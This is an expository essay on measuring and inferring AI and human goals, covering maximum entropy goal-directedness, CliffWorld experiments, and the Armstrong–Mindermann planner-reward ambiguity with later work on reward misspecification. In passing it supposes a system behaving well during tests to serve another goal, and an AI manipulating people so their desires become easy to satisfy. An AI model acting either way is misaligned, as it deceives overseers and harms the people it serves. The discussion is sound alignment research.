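Here m ranges over the family for the utility function U, a_t is the action in situation s_t, n is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over the runs that π produces.

The best prediction for the first mouse is its own policy, whose average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 nats. A uniform guess gets ln(1/2) = −0.69 nats, so the score is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The score in bits is how much an observer saves per move by using the goal to encode the moves. A plain list of 100 moves takes 100 bits. Knowing the goal and the success rate reduces this to 72 bits for the first mouse and to zero for the mouse that always gets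 the cheese.

For a single decision, every member of the family is a soft-optimal policy:

π_β(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

Q(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy concentrates on the best ones. The mouse that moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time has β = ln 2, so moving toward the cheese has a weight of 2 and moving away has a weight of 1/2.

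If there are several steps, Q has to include what happens later:

Q_t(s, a) = E [ U_t + (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_{t+1}(s′, b)) ],

where s′ is the next situation. For positive β, the logarithm is a softened maximum. With a large β it is close to the value of the best next action, and with a small one it is noticeably higher if many next actions are good. A soft-optimal robot therefore favors cells from which many routes lead to its target. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the most random policy at each level of success is unique and has this form in any Markov decision process, meaning an environment where the next situation depends only on the current one and the action.

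This result gives an algorithm for when the utility function is known. The algorithm starts with some β, computes π_β backward from the last step, and compares the average utility of π_β with that of the observed policy. It raises β if the observed policy does better and lowers β if the observed policy does worse. It stops when the two policies do equally well.

### How success turns into bits

For a known utility function, a policy's score depends only on its average utility. When we add up log π_β over a run, the softened maxima of successive steps cancel on average, leaving β times the average utility minus a term that depends only on where the run starts. The mouse that prefers the left therefore also scores 0.28 bits, although an observer who knew its preference could save 0.51 bits per move.

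MEG thus measures success in bits, based on how rare that success is. Over 100 trials, the mouse that gets the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 27.8 bits. A mouse that moves at random has less than a 2^−27.8 chance, about one in 230 million, of getting the cheese at least 80 times. This measure is very close to Yudkowsky's optimization power.

It also means that soft-optimal policies don't answer Shimi's objection about the average chess player. Against a grandmaster, this player loses every game, as a random player would, so both score zero if the utility counts only wins. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities, so an agent that does its best can get the top score on a task it doesn't solve perfectly. This helps with a weak player who sometimes wins, but against the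 grandmaster even the average player's best effort wins no more games than random play, so there is still no difference to measure.

### What the theorems guarantee

Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged because only the fitted β changes. If β were fixed instead, the score would depend on the scale of the utility function. With β = 1, doubling the utility raises the log-probability of a move toward the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018 nats, so the mouse that always succeeds would look more goal-directed even though its behavior is the same. For the 80 percent mouse, doubling would lower the average log-probability from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing.

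The score can't fall below zero, since the uniform policy always belongs to the family. It can't exceed the sum of log n over all decisions, and a policy reaches that limit if it is the only optimal one. Where several actions are equally good, even an optimal policy scores below the limit. On the open 100 by 100 grid, for example, heading for the target saves only about one of the two bits per move.

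If the actions have no effect on the utility, the score is zero, because all policies then have the same average utility and the family contains only the uniform policy. The same is true of the mouse in a maze without cheese. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* grants that the theorem may deal with a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, but replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. It argues that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed then depends on what "affecting the utility" means. But if the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, every policy does equally well and the score is again zero. If it also depends on how soon the mouse gets there, the goal is different and the score can be positive.

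The last theorem concerns what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose a robot leaves parcels at a loading dock in the evening, and 90 percent of the parcels at the dock reach the customer the next day, whatever else the robot does. An observer can replace a utility of 1 for each delivered parcel with 0.9 for each parcel at the dock. Every policy has the same average utility under both, so the two utility functions give the same family of predictions. In general, if actions affect a variable T only through variables S, the highest score for any utility over S is at least as high as that for any utility over T. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting for its final result, but can't tell from the score whether the robot's goal is to have parcels delivered or only to have them at the dock.

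Whether the mouse gets the cheese depends on both the mouse's final position and the cheese's location. A mouse that always gets the cheese ends up on the left half the time, so it scores zero for position alone but a full bit for getting the cheese.

### Policies that minimize a utility

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit. Scale invariance implies this, since multiplying the utility by −1 must leave the score unchanged, and the family includes policies with negative β. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. Always missing the cheese is as unlikely by accident as always getting it. They also describe a signed version that gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than random.

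Description length favors the unsigned version, because minimizing U is the same as maximizing −U and the minus sign adds hardly anything to the description. A sign is useful for showing whether a system works for or against one particular goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* gives worse-than-random performance a negative value for this purpose. The "intention quotient" in the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) places an agent's success on a scale from the worst possible policy to the best. The mouse that avoids the cheese gets 0 and one that moves at random gets 0.5, so consistent avoidance is scored as less intentional than random movement.

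### Wind, cliffs and wider goals

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and heads for the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than its action would. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else. They computed MEG for this known reward. They also computed it for an unknown reward, by fitting a small neural network that assigns a reward to each square so as to predict the actions as well as possible.

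The first experiment mixed random actions into an optimal policy at rates from 0.1 to 0.9. The score for the known reward was 2.4 nats at a rate of 0.1, 0.2 nats at 0.5, and below 0.01 nats from 0.7 on. The score for the fitted reward fell from 26.1 nats to 2.9 and then to about 0.1. As the actions approach uniform randomness, no reward over the squares predicts them.

The second experiment used optimal policies without random actions and widened the goal from one square to four.

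| Goal squares | Known reward (nats) | Fitted reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A wider goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. But the optimal policy still heads for the nearest goal squares, and a fitted reward can give reward only for reaching those squares. This narrower goal is harder to reach by accident, so its score stays high.

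The known-reward score departs from the pattern by rising slightly from three squares to four. In the first row, the fitted reward does worse than the known one, although the known reward is also a reward over squares and the fitting should have found one about as good. Fitting a neural network can stop at a local optimum, so the algorithm gives only a lower bound when the utility is unknown.

The drop from 37.8 nats for an optimal policy to 2.4 with one random action in ten is surprisingly large, probably because random actions near the cliff lose a lot of utility and only average utility counts. Suppose an agent faces low-stakes and high-stakes decisions equally often, each between two actions. A mistake loses 1 unit of utility in a low-stakes decision and 20 in a high-stakes one, and the agent makes a mistake 5 percent of the time in both. A soft-optimal policy makes high-stakes mistakes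 exponentially less often than low-stakes ones, so matching the agent's high-stakes mistakes requires a low β, at which the low-stakes decisions look almost random. The best single β saves 0.70 bits on each high-stakes decision but only 0.11 on each low-stakes one. The ε-greedy model of Orseau and colleagues would save 0.71 bits on each decision of either kind. Soft-optimal policies suit agents whose mistakes depend on the stakes, but they can badly underrate an agent that makes mistakes equally often whatever the stakes.

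### A goal that costs nothing to state

MEG has no penalty for the length of the utility function, so the fitted reward's extra detail doesn't lower its score. With four goal squares, the fitted reward saves about 24 bits (16.5 nats) more per run than the true one. Stating a separate reward for each of the 40 squares might take eight bits per square, or 320 bits in total. If the agent has four possible moves and always makes the same one in a given square, a table of its policy takes only 80 bits and predicts every move. By description length, the fitted reward is a useful description only if a short rule such as "reward the nearest goal squares" can replace it. Such a rule may well work here, but MEG doesn't measure whether it does.

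MEG doesn't compare a goal with a mechanical explanation of the same behavior, so it can also score a habit as goal-directed. On an open grid, for example, the robot that always moves up scores nearly two bits per move for the goal of reaching the top row.

The utility function still needs some restriction, or the behavior-copying reward would give every deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty on complex utility functions as one option. Their own solution is to let the observer choose which variables the utility may depend on, excluding the system's actions. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

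Leaving actions out of the utility function's variables isn't always enough to stop it from merely copying behavior, because in a grid without wind the sequence of positions reveals almost every move. If the variables include the position at every step, a triangle running in circles would count as highly goal-directed. In the CliffWorld experiments, the utility is a sum of rewards for individual squares, and these rewards can't depend on the path. This restriction excludes many utility functions that would merely copy behavior, but it also limits the goals an observer can detect.

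### What the chosen variables leave out

An observer who measures the wrong variables can miss a goal altogether. Suppose there is cheese on both sides and the mouse always goes to the larger piece. If the observer records only whether the mouse gets cheese, every policy does equally well, so the score is zero. If the observer also records the size of the piece, the score is 1 bit.

The score also depends on how the observer records actions. Suppose the observer records one of eight headings instead of left or right, and four of them lead to the cheese. A mouse that always takes the same one of these four still saves only 1 bit, but the maximum is now 3 bits, so the mouse gets a third of the maximum score instead of all of it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness, and a low score doesn't show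 that the system has no goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a related problem about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any piece, or anything that relieves its hunger. If these goals always coincide in the observed runs, they predict the same moves and get the same score. An experimenter can often tell them apart, for instance by swapping the cheese for another food, but no finite set of experiments can distinguish every pair of possible goals. Penalizing description length would at least rank the goals that fit equally well, which MEG cannot do.

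Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that any measurement of agency requires a reference frame, which includes the boundary of the system, the causal variables and a principle for separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones. They give maximum entropy as one example of such a principle. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of reference frames to later work. They argue convincingly that a frame is needed, but less convincingly that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Once an observer has fixed the variables, the mouse's score follows from its behavior and its surroundings. The observer who records the size of the cheese also learns everything the other observer does, which is a good reason to prefer the richer set of variables.

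### Behavior in new situations

The average in the formula runs over the situations that the policy leads to. Two robots might have the same policy except in one cell, at the entrance of a building, where one turns left into a maze and the other turns right into a hall. If both would head for a target in the maze but wander at random in the hall, the first robot can score hundreds of bits and the second close to zero.

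Measuring again after changing the environment would reveal more. *Discovering Agents*, an earlier method that inspired MEG, defines an agent as a system that adapts its policy when someone changes how its environment works. MacDermott and colleagues object that the observer has to label some variables as mechanisms, and that the method finds an agent in the mouse example only with these labels. MEG doesn't need the labels, but as defined it covers only one distribution of situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying it to altered environments as future work. Even in a single environment, recorded actions aren't enough to compute MEG, because the calculation also depends on what other policies would have achieved. Computing MEG may also be intractable in large environments.

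Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, include the changes in their definition of an agent, which must respond rationally to its utility function in every setting of the model's other mechanisms. A constant utility function also passes this test, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings. The robot that always moves up fails this condition because it moves up wherever the target is. Unlike MEG, which gives a number of bits, this definition gives only a yes or no.

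Jørgensen and colleagues also apply the idea to groups. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the actor chooses actions that the critic predicts will earn a high reward, and the critic is trained to predict accurately. Neither part directly maximizes the reward, but a simpler causal model that treats the two as one reward-maximizing agent can predict what they do together. The models also let each agent's policy depend on the others' policies, which partly answers another objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that models of a single agent can't represent two mice reacting to each other.

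Knowing a system's goal may still not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, always takes the one it expects to work best, and has learned exactly how each treatment affects patients and their blood pressure. A second drug then holds every patient's blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen so far, but they give different success rates under the new conditions. In one model, the first treatment now works in 20 percent of cases and the second in 80 percent, while in the other the rates are 80 and 40 percent. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has watched all its past choices can't tell which treatment it will pick, because that depends on which model it has learned. Bellot and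 colleagues prove exactly when past behavior rules out a choice in such a changed environment. It does so more readily if the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

A system might also behave well during a test because doing so serves some other goal. Arghal and colleagues give this as a reason to examine a model's internal representations as well as its behavior.

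## How the choice of planner changes the inferred goal

The measures so far all fix in advance how a system turns a goal into actions. Orseau and colleagues, for example, assume a nearly optimal agent, and MacDermott and colleagues assume a soft-optimal one. People fit neither model well, because their mistakes follow patterns. To learn a person's goals, an observer might therefore infer the planner and the reward function together and keep the simplest combination that fits the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this doesn't work.

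### Splitting a policy into two parts

Their argument assumes that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer can't help. Rewards are bounded, and a planner is any function from reward functions to policies, however irrational its choices. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

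According to Theorem 1 of the paper, for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The policy alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of reward functions from behavior, also has milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward never changes which policy is best, so that ambiguity is harmless. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes most of the other mild ones. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 remains, because a planner's output can be independent of the reward function in every environment.

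An observer who acts on the person's behalf can't guarantee low regret by being cautious either. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that for every policy the observer could follow, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret any policy could have. To infer R from π with Bayes' rule, the observer needs P(π | R), which is the sum of P(π | R, p) P(p) over all planners p, and so has to start with a prior over planners.

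### One policy in a corridor of five cells

A robot in a corridor of five cells moves left in cell 1 and right in cells 2 to 5. If it starts in cell 1, the wall keeps it there, and from anywhere else it goes to cell 5 and stays there.

The first planner is far-sighted and counts each reward 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier. Suppose that a step ending in cell 1 gives a reward of 1, a step ending in cell 5 gives r, and all other steps give 0. From cell 2, going left and staying in cell 1 yields a discounted total of 10. Going right reaches cell 5 on the third step, and staying there yields 8.1r. The robot goes right, so r is more than 1.23. From cell 1, going right would yield 7.29r, but the robot stays, so r is less than 1.37.

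If each reward counts half as much as one a step earlier, the same reasoning puts r between 4 and 8. The two ranges don't overlap, so an observer who misjudges how much the robot discounts later rewards will misjudge how much more it values cell 5.

A greedy planner considers only the next step. With rewards at the two ends, it would go left from cell 2, so matching the behavior requires a different reward function. The behavior-copying reward works, and so does a reward for the cell where each step ends, though the latter requires a suitable value for every cell, such as 1, 0, 2, 3 and 4.

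The negation of a planner p is the planner −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R). If p maximizes reward, −p minimizes it. To get the robot's policy from the negated far-sighted planner, the observer has to assign the lowest reward to the two ends of the corridor.

| Planner | Reward function that yields the policy | Apparent goal |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted (0.9 per step) | 1 in cell 1, 1.3 in cell 5 | Cell 5, if it isn't too far away |
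| Short-sighted (0.5 per step) | 1 in cell 1, 6 in cell 5 | Cell 5, which is worth six times as much |
| Greedy | 1 for the robot's own move in each cell, 0 otherwise | Making exactly these moves |
| Negated far-sighted | −1 in cell 1, −1.3 in cell 5 | Staying away from both ends, which it fails to do |
| Reward-ignoring | Any | None that behavior could reveal |

An assistant that trusted the first row would carry the robot to cell 5, while one that trusted the fourth row would keep it in the middle of the corridor.

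### Three pairs that are always nearly the simplest

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs that exist for every policy π, and call them degenerate:

- the planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- the greedy planner, with the behavior-copying reward R_π
- the negated greedy planner, with −R_π.

The last pair works because the two minus signs cancel. None of the three pairs helps identify where the person goes wrong, because under the first two the person never makes a mistake and under the last every action is a mistake.

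All three degenerate pairs are very simple relative to the policy, so a preference for simplicity does not exclude them. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to output π. Given π, "return this policy for any input" defines the reward-ignoring planner, and "return 1 if the action matches this policy" defines R_π. The greedy planner is a loop that finds the action with the largest reward. A few fixed instructions therefore convert any compatible pair into any of the degenerate ones.

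The number of bits these instructions take depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if each of four conversions always adds at most c bits to the length of the shortest program. Three of the conversions produce the degenerate pairs, and the fourth turns (p, R) into (−p, −R). The condition is necessary because someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for whichever pair they favor.

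Let m be the length in bits of the shortest program for any pair compatible with π. Converting that pair into any of the three degenerate pairs gives a program of at most m + c bits. Each degenerate pair is also compatible with π, so its program needs at least m bits. All three degenerate pairs are therefore within c bits of the minimum.

Under the same condition, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward changes the description length by at most c bits, because converting (p, R) into (−p, −R), or back, adds at most c bits. In practice the difference may be close to zero, as with the minus sign in MEG.

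The proof doesn't show that a simplicity prior gives a degenerate pair a higher probability than the intended pair, the one that matches human judgments about what the person wants and where the person errs. If c is 20 bits, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit can still make the intended pair about a million times as probable as a degenerate one. Whether it does depends on how complex the intended pair is.

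### The part that remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is far more complex than the simplest one, and give three informal arguments. One is that human irrationality is very detailed. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner must specify the strength of this bias for every item and every person.

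They also argue that the policy doesn't contain this information. American and Indian participants explained the same behavior differently, and people change their minds about what is rational, or even about their own values, when someone presents an argument or reorders the questions. Choosing one pair therefore adds information about the person judging. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior and haven't found one.

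NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews of the submitted version. One reviewer objected that this version didn't justify its formal assumption about the complexity of human biases, which included a specific constant. The reviewer found the reply convincing and raised the score, but still thought that Everitt and colleagues had already proved most of the theorem about regret. Another reviewer complained that the paper contained no experiments with people, and noted that existing methods perform well enough without any guarantee of finding the true reward. That is a reasonable defense of using inferred rewards to imitate someone, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know the person's goal.

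Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, accepted the proof but disputed the conjecture. If the intended pair is the shortest way to produce the policy, then a degenerate pair contains the intended planner and reward inside its copy of the policy, plus a wrapper. The degenerate pair is therefore longer, and a search in order of length finds the intended pair first. Human biases add detail to the intended pair, but they also make the policy longer, so they don't weaken this argument.

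Kokotajlo also argued that the same reasoning would apply to physics. Physicists look for laws and initial conditions that together produce the history of the universe. One could instead choose "laws" that ignore the initial conditions and output that history. This pair is nearly as short as the best one. The true laws are also complicated, and physicists haven't finished finding them. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

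Stuart Armstrong replied that physicists would be done once they could predict everything, whereas an observer who can predict a person perfectly still has to decide which part of the person's policy is preference. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need their division, to work out what would have happened if, for example, someone had published the nuclear launch codes.

Armstrong then compared the pairs to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture and another unpacks into the same picture plus an unrelated one, the second file must be larger. The intended pair is like the second file because it yields both the policy and a detailed record of biases. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the two pictures are unrelated, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple way to derive the biases from the policy, but took the failure to find one as evidence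 that none exists.

Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains unproved, and the failure to find a simple procedure is weak evidence about the shortest program. But the comparison with physics fails when signs are swapped. Swapping the signs of all electric charges gives an equally simple theory with the same predictions, so it doesn't matter that physicists call the electron's charge negative. Swapping the signs of a planner and a reward function also leaves every prediction unchanged, but an assistant that acts on the swapped reward function does the opposite of what the person wants. Kokotajlo, too, suspected that simplicity is not enough. The simplest account of a human mind will probably have many parts, and people will disagree about which to call the reward.

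### Penalizing computation or lopsided pairs

Adding running time to the measure doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program length and another that adds the running time itself. The reward-ignoring planner takes about as long to run as the policy, so neither measure penalizes it. The greedy planner evaluates R_π once for each action, and each evaluation runs the policy. With four actions, this takes four times as long as running the policy once, which adds only two bits under the logarithmic measure.

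Under the other measure the penalty could be large, but a slightly longer planner avoids it. This planner reads the program for the reward function, detects the form "return 1 if the action matches this policy", and runs the policy once. This works only if planners receive the text of the program and not just the reward function it computes.

Another proposal is to require that the planner and the reward function have similar complexity. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, since each has one trivial part. But an observer can divide the states into two groups by some simple rule, let the planner ignore the reward in one group, and use the behavior-copying reward in the other. The planner then encodes part of the policy and the reward encodes the rest, but the pair is no more informative than before. Armstrong similarly told Kokotajlo that two bits of information exclude the three known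 pairs but leave others that are almost as degenerate, and that excluding all of those amounts to specifying the intended pair by hand.

### A planner shared by many systems

The compression account also requires the planner to be generic, meaning that the observer fixes it in advance and uses the same one for many systems. The reward-ignoring planner is not generic because it contains the system's policy, so each new system would need a new planner.

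The greedy planner passes because it doesn't refer to any particular system. But a reward that copies behavior is about as long as the policy it copies, so the planner and reward together don't shorten the description. In the five-cell corridor, the reward and the policy each take five bits.

A reward function can also contain a planner. Its program might use a far-sighted planner and a simple goal to work out the best action, then assign that action a reward of 1. Suppose the far-sighted planner takes 1,000 bits and each of 100 robots has a goal of 20 bits. Stating the planner once and the goals separately takes 3,000 bits. If the greedy planner is used with 100 separate reward functions, each containing its own copy of the far-sighted planner, the total is over 102,000 bits. If the reward functions may share code, they need only one copy, and the difference almost disappears. The saving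 from a generic planner therefore depends on a rule that robots may share a planner but their reward functions may not share code, just as the saving in the earlier sections depended on the rival description having no planner.

The observer sets the sign of the inferred goals by choosing a planner that maximizes or minimizes utility, before looking at any behavior. Sharing one planner across 100 goals doesn't remove this choice, because a minimizing planner is as generic as a maximizing one, and the negated goals take as many bits as the originals.

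Looking inside the system might help identify its goal. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have inferred from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, yet both explain the call. Inspecting her decision procedure could show whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose, but only if the observer knows which part of it represents her chance of winning.

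The results about planner-reward pairs mainly affect which goal an observer can infer from a policy, and have less bearing on whether the policy has goal-like structure. For the robot that heads for a target on the 100 by 100 grid, a maximizing planner with a reward at the target saves nearly 19,000 bits compared with the table, and a minimizing planner with a penalty at the target saves the same amount. An observer who can't choose between the two still has excellent evidence that the target matters to the robot's behavior.

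Fixing the planner in advance has a disadvantage when someone interferes with the system. If a drug or a manipulative advertisement changes what a person does, an observer who assumes an always-rational planner has to interpret the new behavior as a new desire. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner that is rational except under such influence also fits the behavior, and leaves the original reward function unchanged. An AI that used the always-rational planner could gain by changing people so that they pursue something easy to provide. If the influence affects many people in the same way, a generic planner could include the exception too, but simplicity alone wouldn't favor including it.

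Observers can learn about the planner from cases where they already know the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behavior on tasks with known rewards and using it to learn to infer reward directly from behavior. This is consistent with the theorem, because the known rewards supply information that behavior alone does not contain, including the reward's sign.

### Do intelligent policies have definite goals?

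Kosoy disagreed with Armstrong and expected the ambiguity to shrink for sufficiently intelligent policies. Kosoy conjectured that for any utility function U, set of beliefs and small margin, there is a threshold of goal-directed intelligence that limits how much the inferred goals can conflict. If a policy exceeds the threshold both for U and for another utility function V, with whatever beliefs go with V, then a policy that is optimal for V comes within that margin of the best result on U. V might be written differently from U, but optimizing V would still serve U almost perfectly.

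Kosoy's definition already excludes the negated goal. A policy that is excellent for U is terrible for −U, so very simple policies do at least as well as that policy on −U, and −U gets a low score. As with any generic planner, the exclusion depends on assuming that agents maximize.

A commenter objected that two utility functions can have the same optimal policy, so the conjecture wouldn't allow an observer to infer U. Kosoy replied that inferring U was not necessarily the aim. An assistant with more computing power than the observed agent might find a better policy for the agent's goal than the agent can, even without identifying the goal uniquely. Kosoy later wrote that the conjecture as formally stated was probably false, though another version might be true.

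A conjecture about every goal above a threshold can fail. Suppose a program plays superb chess, and U rewards only chess. Suppose V gives half a point for chess at that level and a full point for breaking a long cipher, and there is time for only one of the two. The program gets half a point on V. To match it, another policy would have to play equally well or break the cipher. If both are hard enough, the program exceeds the threshold for V as well as for U, but the optimal policy for V breaks the cipher and never plays chess. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a longer cipher takes hardly any more bits to state. Choosing the goal with the highest score would help if the scores are finite, because V takes more bits to state than U and matching the program's performance is no harder on V than on U. A conjecture about the best-scoring goal therefore seems more promising.

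### How far a wrong planner distorts the reward

Observers usually assume a soft-optimal planner. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this assumption on simulated people with various biases. The inferred rewards were far less accurate when the observer assumed the wrong planner than when the observer knew the person's biases. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without noticing a more distant one. An observer who assumes soft-optimal planning concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger than the nearby one.

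In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that an observer who is even slightly wrong about how the agent discounts later rewards, or about how the environment works, has no guarantee of inferring a roughly correct reward function. This holds for optimal planners, soft-optimal planners and a related kind that values randomness in its actions. Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale from 0, for reward functions that rank all policies in the same order, to 1. They show that the observer cannot be guaranteed an error below 0.5, a level at which the inferred and true reward functions have almost nothing in common.

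For example, the corridor robot's reward function could also include a reward of 90 for entering cell 5, a penalty of 10 for each further step spent there and a penalty of 100 for leaving. The robot's planner discounts by 0.9 per step, so entering and staying adds 90 − 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 0, and entering and leaving at once adds 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. These terms therefore don't change the robot's behavior, and they still wouldn't if all three amounts were a thousand times larger. For a planner that discounts by 0.8, however, entering and staying adds 50, which is a strong reason to go there. An observer who assumes 0.8 would expect the original and modified reward functions to produce very different behavior, although the actual robot behaves the same under both.

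This result describes the worst case. If only the two ends of the corridor can have rewards, an observer who assumes 0.89 instead of 0.9 infers that r is between 1.26 and 1.42 instead of between 1.23 and 1.37. The compression account favors short reward functions, which excludes many of the large components that cancel out, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this excludes enough of them.

Misjudging how random the agent is does less harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that soft-optimal models tolerate any error in the rationality parameter. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that soft-optimal behavior depends only on the product of the rationality parameter and the reward, so an observer who assumes half the true rationality infers rewards twice as large. The error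 can still matter when data is limited. In experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slightly underestimating an expert's rationality seemed to work better than overestimating it.

An observer who assumes less about the planner can infer less about the goal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average regret eventually vanishes, they can infer the preferred action in each state but nothing general about how the agent ranks the others. The paper bounds the error in the whole inferred reward function when the observer assumes soft-optimal choices.

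An error in the assumed planner can also show up in the inferred reward as a desire the agent doesn't have. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tests this with agents that notice only part of a scene containing cones, parked cars and patches of ice. It fits their behavior with an ordinary model that assumes unlimited attention and includes an unknown bonus for visiting ice. An agent that crosses ice because it didn't notice it can then appear to like ice.

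Experiments with people suggest that the distortion is sometimes modest. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared a standard planner with one whose foresight is limited and varies with the situation. They used existing data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The limited planner predicted 65 percent of the pedestrians' actions and 72 percent of the drivers', compared with 55 and 63 percent for the standard planner. Yet the reward functions inferred with the two planners were similar, with correlations of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. When the limited planner was trained again from a different starting point, its new reward functions had correlations of 0.80 and 0.87 with its original ones, so changing the planner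 altered the inferred reward only a little more than repeating the training did.

A wrong planner matters more when conditions change. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, simulated a controller that plans ten steps ahead, takes one step and then plans again. They inferred its objective from eight observed actions and used it to predict what the controller would do in new states if it planned only four or two steps ahead. With the correct planner, the average error was 0.16 for four steps and 0.38 for two. Assuming a planner that plans once and never replans roughly doubled the errors, to 0.33 and 0.79. Copying the policy without inferring an objective gave errors of 0.70 and 1.86. When Jin and colleagues added 5 percent noise to the observed actions, the two planners did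 about equally well and copying the policy remained far worse. An objective inferred with a somewhat wrong planner can therefore still predict behavior under new conditions much better than a copy of the old policy does.

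## How the reference machine changes the verdict

An observer who has settled on a planner still has to choose a language, and every description length depends on that choice. On a 5 by 5 grid, describing a robot by its goal of reaching a target takes about 27 fewer bits than a table of its moves, not counting the planner. Suppose two observers do count the planner. One uses a language with planning built in, where calling the planner takes 10 bits, and the other uses a plainer language, where writing it out takes 1,000. The goal description is then about 17 bits shorter than the table for the first observer and about 973 bits longer for the second. Only the first would call the robot goal-directed, though neither has made a mistake.

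On a 100 by 100 grid, describing the behavior by its goal saves about 10,200 bits in the first language and 9,200 in the second, so the observers agree that the behavior is goal-directed. They disagree only on grids between 4 and 30 cells wide.

### The cost of translating there and back

The invariance theorem limits how far two languages can disagree. Suppose machine U needs an interpreter of a bits to run programs written for machine V, and V needs one of b bits to run programs written for U. On U, the shortest direct description of a policy has A bits and the shortest goal description has B, so the goal saves A − B. V can't have a direct description shorter than A − a bits, because U could run it through the interpreter and beat its own shortest one. V's shortest goal description has at most B + b bits. On V, the goal therefore saves at least

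(A − B) − (a + b) bits.

A verdict is robust only when the saving exceeds the total number of bits needed to translate between the machines in both directions. With a smaller saving the machines may still agree, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In the grid example both observers write the table in the same way, so only the planner's 990 extra bits matter. The first observer's saving exceeds 990 bits once the grid reaches 31 by 31, and the second observer agrees from that size on.

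The argument assumes that the distinction between direct descriptions and goal descriptions is the same on both machines. If V has a built-in planning instruction, a rule that excludes planners from direct descriptions has to exclude that instruction too.

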